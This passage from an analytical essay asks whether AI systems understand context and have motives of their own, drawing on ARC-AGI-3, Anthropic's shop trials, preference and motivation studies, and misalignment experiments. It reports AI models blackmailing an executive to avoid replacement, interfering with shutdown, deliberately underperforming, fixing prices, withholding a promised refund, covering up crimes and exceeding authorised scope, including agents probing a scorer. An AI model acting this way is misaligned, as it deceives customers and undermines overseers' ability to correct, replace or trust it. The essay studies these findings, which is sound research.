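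OpenAI had found the same thing with Sol in July. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, Sol lost the oldest part of it too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

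It is fair between models, but it may be less fair between models and people. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The higher score therefore seems better for comparing models with humans. Under the conditions that produced that score, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

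A player who can keep only a few notes has to judge what will be relevant later, often before understanding the game. This resembles the problem that attention left unsolved, of finding the crucial household note from last spring. Poor judgement about what to keep may therefore explain part of the gap between the two scores. Training probably explains another part, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available.

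Neither harness tells a model how to play. Other harnesses do, so their results are poor evidence of the model's own ability. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness built by researchers who had seen a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness with as much human intelligence built in as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April, when the best unaided models scored below 1% on the private ones.

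How Astra played is better evidence of understanding than its high score alone, which measures performance. It wrote notes in a shorthand it had devised for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record an ordered plan for changing parts of a mechanism. Under the standard harness these notes were its main memory, so they must have contributed to its play. When researchers let it run code, it wrote programs that modelled a game and checked their predictions against what happened next. This looks like building and correcting a model of an unfamiliar situation.

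The games still leave out most of what makes the household robot's job difficult. Models are told "Your goal is to win", so they have to find out what winning involves but not whether to try. Each game has fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Developers can also train models on large numbers of similar puzzles. The private games differ from the public ones to make this harder, but they use the same screen and controls.

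### Keeping a shop

Running a shop has no set end point, and much of what customers and owners expect goes unsaid. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system. It was good at tracking down unusual products, but the shop's assets fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

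Most of the mistakes had little to do with missing facts. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It charged $3 for a cola that employees could get free from a nearby fridge, even after a customer mentioned this. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, even though nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

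Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, the model may have understood the shop's finances and still agreed to ruinous discounts when people asked for them. Even then, it would lack part of contextual understanding, which as defined here includes acting on what matters.

A second trial, reported in December 2025, used newer Claude models with better tools for tracking stock and customers, and the business mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as having the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. People had written down some of the context for the agent, as Minsky would have done, but in a form the model could interpret. The agent still missed things that no procedure covered. It was ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price until someone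 mentioned that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. When *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a similar machine, its reporters talked it into giving away stock, including a games console.

Toughness alone does not solve the problem. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a simulated vending business run by Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It made more money than any earlier model, but it also told a customer that a refund was coming and then decided not to send it. In a version with competitors, it arranged to fix prices. We would expect a human manager to know that the same instructions didn't permit cheating. The model clearly knew what the customer expected, so it seems to have noticed the norm but given it no weight. The simulation may have made this more likely, since a model that recognises a game may treat its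 customers as part of it.

### Evidence of understanding

Some philosophers think none of these results could show that a model understands. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that to mean something by an utterance is to make a commitment that others can challenge and hold the speaker accountable for. In his view, only the human in a conversation with a model does this, and no behaviour can prove otherwise, because meaning depends on the speaker's position in a social practice, not its abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems such a position.

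The shop supports Fenoglio's view of accountability, since Anthropic bore the loss when the model promised a discount. But someone can understand context without being accountable. A six-year-old who warns a visitor about a wobbly chair has picked out what matters, although nobody would hold the child liable if the visitor fell. Fenoglio's argument, if correct, establishes who is responsible for the robot's mistakes, but not whether the robot will notice the mousetrap.

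Evidence about understanding in this narrower sense has to help explain why a system succeeds. The altered Othello board and the detour test do this, but scores on Winograd schemas and the shop's takings do not, because several quite different processes could produce them. Researchers could combine the two methods in a household model by finding the internal state that represents the guest's peanut allergy and changing it to represent a wool allergy. If the model understood the situation, it should then leave the mousetrap alone and remove the wool blanket from the guest's chair, even in a house it had never seen. If it kept hiding the peanuts, something other than the guest's allergy would be driving its behaviour.

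### Jaeger's four abilities

The evidence against Jaeger is clearest for one of the four abilities he says cannot be formalized, creating new representations. Nobody programmed the Othello network to sort discs into "mine" and "theirs", and Astra devised its own shorthand for games it had not met before. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 also turned puzzles into algebra and formulated equations for reflections. Jaeger could object that humans invented algebra and the models had read about it, but human scientists also build new notations from ones they were taught.

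The models show much more common sense in words than in action. They can explain why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase, and could surely explain why nobody pays $3 for something that is free a few steps away, yet one model running a shop kept charging $3 for such an item. Jaeger's claim that algorithms cannot use common-sense knowledge at all now looks wrong, but the shop example gives some support to the weaker claim that they use it unreliably when nobody prompts them to.

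It is harder to judge how well current systems handle ambiguity. Players have to discover the rules of the puzzle games, but each game has a right answer, so in Jaeger's terms the games are small worlds. The shop is closer to a large world, where he would expect a machine to fail. Results there improved within a year, partly because the models were better and partly because people had defined the task more clearly.

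None of these tests shows a system setting its own goals. Astra worked out what would count as winning, but it had already been instructed to win. The shopkeeper chose what to stock to make a profit for somebody else. Both chose their sub-goals freely, but their tasks required no more than that, so the tests give little evidence about whether either would adopt a goal that nobody had given it.

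## Whether current systems act on motives of their own

The third disagreement between the main views is about whether anything motivates current systems besides the tasks people set them. Those who think only living things have purposes expect that nothing does, while those who think training can produce goals expect to find at least a few cases.

Suppose the household robot breaks a cup and hides the pieces. It may have a motive to avoid blame, but it may also just have a habit of pushing small objects out of sight. A motive in the sense used here should leave four marks that researchers can test for:

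- Persistence: if somebody removes the sofa, the robot finds another hiding place.
- Trade-offs: it gives up something else, such as finishing the floor on time, to hide the pieces.
- Effort: it takes more trouble over an heirloom than over a cheap mug.
- An internal cause: if researchers weaken the right state inside the robot, it leaves the pieces where they fell.

Effort belongs on the list because a goal normally directs a system's resources. Chai and Railton include this in their account of goal-directedness and count both energy and thinking as resources. For the motive to be the robot's own, it must also operate when nobody has asked for it, because a robot whose owner told it to hide breakages could show all four marks while serving the owner's purpose.

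### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in language models by asking them to choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, because order can affect the choice, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

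They then searched for a set of values that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the parrot has an average value of 1.5, the property right has 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time.

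Values of this kind predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also rarely contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. These models also valued a gamble at roughly the average value of its possible outcomes. In open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. A probe could estimate the values from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

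Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It did not state this exchange rate. The researchers calculated it by fitting a curve to the value of saving N people from each country:

value = a × ln N + b

If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, ten lives in the first count as much as one in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

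Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. A consistent ranking meets two of the conditions for expressing a purpose as a reward, completeness and transitivity. But a novelist could answer hundreds of such questions as one of her characters would, with few contradictions, without wanting any of the things the character wants. The values of different models also grew more alike as the models became more capable, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. This convergence would make sense if the models had all learned a similar picture of what an assistant should prefer. The models could still have motives, since people who grow up together also come to want similar things.

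One part of the questionnaire bears on self-protection. It described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models tended to rank these futures lower the more the reversal conflicted with their present values. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that current models actively resist having their values changed. The models gave up nothing by choosing an answer, so the questionnaire could not show whether they would give anything up for the outcomes they ranked highly.

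### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they chose. They first repeated the questionnaire with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, using outcomes such as saving people of a given nationality, saving animals or adopting a policy. The fitted values predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the rankings were very orderly.

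Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and included a promise that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other, with everything else the same. Three language models judged by majority vote which of the two texts was better, without seeing the promises. This gave 8,400 pairs. The researchers also compared other changes to the prompt.

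| First prompt, compared with second | How often the first produced the better text |
|---|---|
| Winning funds a highly ranked outcome, not a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well, or does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class", not "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful, or the prompt names no outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the model to do well improved the text in 25 of them, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Larger differences in value did not help either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a contest with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

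This is strong evidence that the preferences in the questionnaire lack the third mark of a motive. The rats' sudden craving for salt immediately changed how they responded to the lever, but in these models, ranking an outcome highly seems not to affect the work that would bring it about. Training may never have created that link, because an essay does not normally earn a higher score when its sponsor plans to save pandas.

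By contrast, the models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman say this looks like deliberate underperformance. If so, an aversion to causing harm was competing with the instruction to write well, and such competition is the second mark of a motive. But the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and merely mentioning such a cause might disrupt the writing. They could test this by adding a prompt in which the sponsor funds the harmful cause whoever wins. If the models still wrote worse, they would be reacting to the mention of the cause rather than to the consequences of success.

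Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models and measured only the quality of writing. They also cite a study by Katarina Slama and others in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on their performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. A preference may influence persistence more easily than quality, since an agent repeatedly has to decide whether to continue.

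### How motivated models say they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) did find links between how motivated models say they are and how they work on tasks. They gave five models 1,305 tasks, ranging from explaining code to counting to a billion. Before each task, the model rated its motivation from 0 to 100. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were older or smaller than Zhou and Ackerman's.

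The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's first and second ratings of the same tasks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a separate session, the researchers offered the model pairs of tasks and told it to choose one from each pair and do it, but stopped it once it had chosen. Models rated the tasks they consistently chose about 12 points higher than those they passed over. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the finished work at 0.33 to 0.41, so they accounted for roughly 11% to 17% of the variation in quality.

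These correlations could arise without a motive. The ratings may reflect the model's estimates of how well it would do each task. Nahum and colleagues found that one component of the ratings reflected mastery and a lack of fear, while another reflected interest, challenge and value. A model's report that it is unmotivated to count to a billion may be a good forecast of how badly the attempt would go.

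The researchers also changed the prompts, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Telling a model that its task was meaningless or futile lowered its reported motivation, its effort and the quality of its work. Promising a $1,000 reward raised reported motivation but had mixed effects on the work. For most of the models, threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain, as it often does with people. However, the futility prompt told the model there was "no point in trying hard", which a model trained to follow instructions could easily treat as permission to do less.

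The researchers asked 162 people to estimate how motivated a typical human, or a typical AI system, would be to do some of the same tasks. The models' ratings correlated slightly more with the estimates for humans (0.47) than with those for AI systems (0.39). For example, models rated their motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter as high, which participants expected of humans but not of AI. A text-only model has no obvious reason to want to walk dogs, so its rating probably describes what a person would want.

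Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they had motivation, but make no claim about an internal state. This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion because the two studies varied different things. Discouragement is a cue about how to approach the task, and models have been trained extensively to respond to such cues. A promise to save lives adds a consequence without changing the task. A model with a motive should respond to the consequence as well. The questionnaire measured only whether a model's choices between outcomes were orderly, not how it responded to either discouragement or a promised consequence.

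The gap between choosing and acting also appears outside writing tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences from standard questionnaires with those inferred from models' moves in strategic games. The models appeared more concerned about their partner's payoff and about the environment in the questionnaires than in the games. Experiments have supported a link between such questionnaires and strategic behaviour in people, but researchers cannot assume that the link holds for language models.

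### Looking for a goal inside the network

None of these studies established which internal state, if any, caused a model to act. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both behaviour and internal activity in GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model. The model received a complete map of a small grid with walls and had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

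GPT-OSS-20B showed the first mark of a motive, persistence when circumstances changed. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But after the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. The simple network that collected useless keys in a video game had received rewards that favoured collecting them, but GPT-OSS-20B had no training on these grids that we know of. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

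This attraction was not part of the assigned task and sometimes interfered with it, so it partly resembles a competing motive. But an association could have the same effect. To tell them apart, researchers could put the key behind an obstacle or make it take several extra steps to reach. A model with a motive to collect keys should go round the obstacle or take the extra steps, while one that merely moves toward familiar objects should mostly fail to reach the key.

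The researchers also trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then checked the model's moves against this reconstructed grid. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been heading for the goal but mistaken about where things were. Some of the agreement could be chance, however, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right.

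Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not yet shown that the state they read from the network causes its behaviour. Changing the network's activity to represent a different position for the model or the goal affected its moves only when they changed every layer at once, which is close to showing the network a different grid. In the Othello network, by contrast, editing the internal board changed the predictions to match. The goal they found also came from the prompt, so even proof of a causal link would have shown only that the model pursued a purpose it had been given.

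### The case that nothing is there

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that looking for motives in a language model is a mistake. They argue that emotions and goals direct human judgement, and that many of these go back to evolved concerns such as the fear of death. In a language model they find only statistical calculation instead. They argue that training on human feedback teaches the model to behave as if it had preferences, without creating anything inside it that resembles a desire or a commitment.

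They support this with an odd result. Some models consistently answered that nobody should harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted torturing a woman for the same purpose. Anyone who rejects harassment out of concern for the victim should find torture worse. Training seems to have attached a strong response to one topic without producing a general concern behind it. The result also shows that a model can rank most outcomes consistently and still lack a coherent value where we would most expect one.

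Zhou and Ackerman's null result supports the sceptics too, and so does the fact that models report wanting to visit animal shelters. But the sceptics' argument from calculation would also rule out motives in animals. A rat's craving for salt consists of electrical and chemical activity, and it is a motive because of what that activity does. If a pattern of numbers in a network reliably steered it toward an outcome, even against competing instructions, and removing the pattern ended the steering, the pattern would be a motive in the sense used here. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still deny that the model *cares*, if caring requires feeling. But their claim that feedback training creates no state resembling a purpose is about what the network contains, and only experiments on networks can establish it.

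### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known evidence for motives in AI comes from tests in which models seemed to protect themselves. In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", which tested 16 models from several developers. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of AI agents that cover up fraud and violent crime, summarises the design. A model worked for a fictional company and could read its emails, which might reveal that another AI with different goals would replace it or that the company was changing direction. In many cases the model acted against the company to defend its original goal, sometimes by blackmail.

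In the main scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, and Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

The blackmail has at least four possible explanations. The model may have had a motive to keep itself running. It may have been imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. The scenario may have prompted the response by placing a threat next to a secret, which made blackmail the expected next step in the story. Or the model may have treated staying in place as a means to the goal the company had given it.

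A blackmail rate of 96% doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because all four predict blackmail. Suppose a survival motive and an instrumental step are equally likely, and either would lead to blackmail 90% of the time. Observing blackmail then leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If the scenario is changed so that the replacement will pursue the same goal, a survival motive might still lead to blackmail 90% of the time, but an instrumental step only 10%. Observing blackmail would then make the odds 9 to 1 in favour of a survival motive. Other changes to the scenario would distinguish between other pairs of explanations.

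| Change to the scenario | Survival motive | Imitation of stories | Response to cues | Step toward the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement has the same goal | Blackmail continues | Continues if it still suits the story | Continues | Stops |
| The threat and the secret lie far apart among dull emails | Continues if the model finds both | Becomes rarer | Becomes rarer | Continues if the model finds both |
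| A polite objection would also prevent the replacement | Model objects politely | Some blackmail continues | Some blackmail continues | Model objects politely |

Lynch and colleagues made the first of these changes. Some models used blackmail even when the replacement shared their goal, which the instrumental explanation does not predict. Some also acted against the company when its goals conflicted with theirs but nobody planned to replace them, which a survival motive does not explain. So no single explanation covers all the results, and different models may have acted for different reasons. The researchers acknowledged that putting so many important facts close together might have made blackmail stand out more than usual.

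Recognising a test also seems to affect the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model was knowingly playing a part for its examiners. Stories could still have influenced it, because a model can continue a familiar plot without identifying it as one in its output. The result also does not show that the model would behave as badly in a real company, since its output may have called the situation real without reflecting a settled view.

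Later work has added evidence but has not settled the question. In Jose and Stastny's fictional trading firm, models behaved worse only after they had learned to cheat, so a model's training affects how it reacts to a threatening scenario. The agents in *I must delete the evidence* covered up crimes, which need not help an agent survive, so bad conduct in a fictional company is not by itself evidence of self-preservation.

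In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reported that some OpenAI models interfered with a shutdown while working through a list of mathematics problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. In their tests, the interference disappeared when the prompt gave the shutdown explicit priority. Palisade then ran further experiments in which some models still interfered despite clear instructions. The original behaviour was at least partly a way to complete an assigned task, and the disagreement is about whether any interference remains once the instructions are unambiguous.

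An experiment that Anthropic researchers reported in April 2026 comes closest to showing the fourth mark of a motive. They found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. In a blackmail scenario, strengthening the desperation pattern made an early version of the model choose blackmail more often, and strengthening the calm pattern made it do so less often. An internal state therefore helped cause the behaviour, and another state could oppose it.

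Models probably acquired these patterns by learning to predict how desperate people talk and act. Imitation and motive can both explain the same behavior, because imitation can explain where a state came from while the state explains what the model does now. But we lack evidence of a stable goal. Desperation can make someone do almost anything, and a state that appears when a scenario becomes threatening and is gone in the next conversation is much less than a drive to survive.

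### Agents that went too far

In tests set in fictional companies, the model may always have been responding to the fiction. In 2026, agents also exceeded their authorised scope in ways that affected real organisations, as in the attack on Hugging Face. METR examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and messages, and concluded that they seemed to be trying to understand the scorer more than to get the answers.

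The simplest explanation is that the agents were trying to do well at their task and learned about the scorer to help them do so. But we might expect an agent that cared only about its score to prefer the answers to information about the scorer. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded these agents so often for working out how a task would be scored that they now do it for its own sake, much as people keep seeking things they once needed only to get something else. The agents would then have a motive that they learned in training and that nobody specified.

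METR's evidence does not easily distinguish these two possibilities. Agents' written reasoning and messages are valuable because they were written during the attack, but a model's account of what it is doing can differ from what causes its behavior. Also, some 1,200 agents were exchanging messages and more than half took part in the attack, so many may have joined because others had. Researchers could give similar agents a task whose score has no consequences, or tell them they have already earned full marks. Agents that were only trying to pass should then lose interest in the scorer, while agents with a motive to understand it should keep investigating.

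The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. In September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such behaviour is a good reason to hold back a model, whatever the cause, but it is weak evidence of a motive, because a system can also exceed its scope by misjudging its limits or taking its assigned task too far. For example, a household robot asked to tidy only the living room may also tidy the study without having any aim other than tidying.

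What the robot does when it exceeds its instructions would be better evidence of its motives than how often it exceeds them. If it strays into the study one day and the garden another, always to finish a job it has started, the job explains the behaviour. If it ends up near the cupboard with the spare batteries whether its owner has asked it to tidy, cook or water the plants, the assigned jobs explain very little. Nothing public about GPT-6.1 Astra shows it overstepping different tasks to reach the same result.

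### What would show a motive

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to find all four marks together in one system, for a single goal absent from its instructions. So far they have found them separately, in different models and for different goals. GPT-OSS-20B pursued a goal persistently, but the goal came from the prompt. Several models wrote worse when their success would cause harm, but nobody has identified the state responsible. Desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 measurably changed what the model did, but didn't direct it toward any one lasting goal.

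Aversion to harm may be the best place to start, because developers train for it and it already seems to affect effort. Researchers could give an agent unrelated jobs, such as booking travel, repairing software and managing stock. In each, good work would sometimes help a harmful project and sometimes not. The prompt would never mention harm, so the agent could learn of the connection only from details it came across while working. If its effort fell only when its own success would cause harm, and fell further when the harm was greater, it would be responding to consequences rather than to alarming words. The researchers would then try to find a single internal state that predicted the drop in all three jobs, and suppress it. If the agent resumed working normally while still describing the harm correctly, the state would have motivated the drop in effort, not only represented the harm.

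The same design could test for a suspected motive to survive or to learn how scoring works. Sceptics would have to predict that no such motive will turn up, and people who believe in emergent values would have to predict which outcome the agent will favour and what it will give up for it. If capable agents' behaviour always followed from their instructions and the cues around them, the sceptics would have the better explanation.

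A positive result would leave open whether the motive belongs to the system or to its developer. A developer could claim an aversion to harm as the company's purpose, since the company trained for it. But shepherds could say the same about a sheepdog's urge to herd, which is the dog's own even though people bred for it. Suppose a user orders the agent to continue and the developer's written policy permits the job, but the agent still works worse because the job will harm somebody. The agent would then be acting against the wishes of both the user and the developer, whose purposes it might otherwise be serving.
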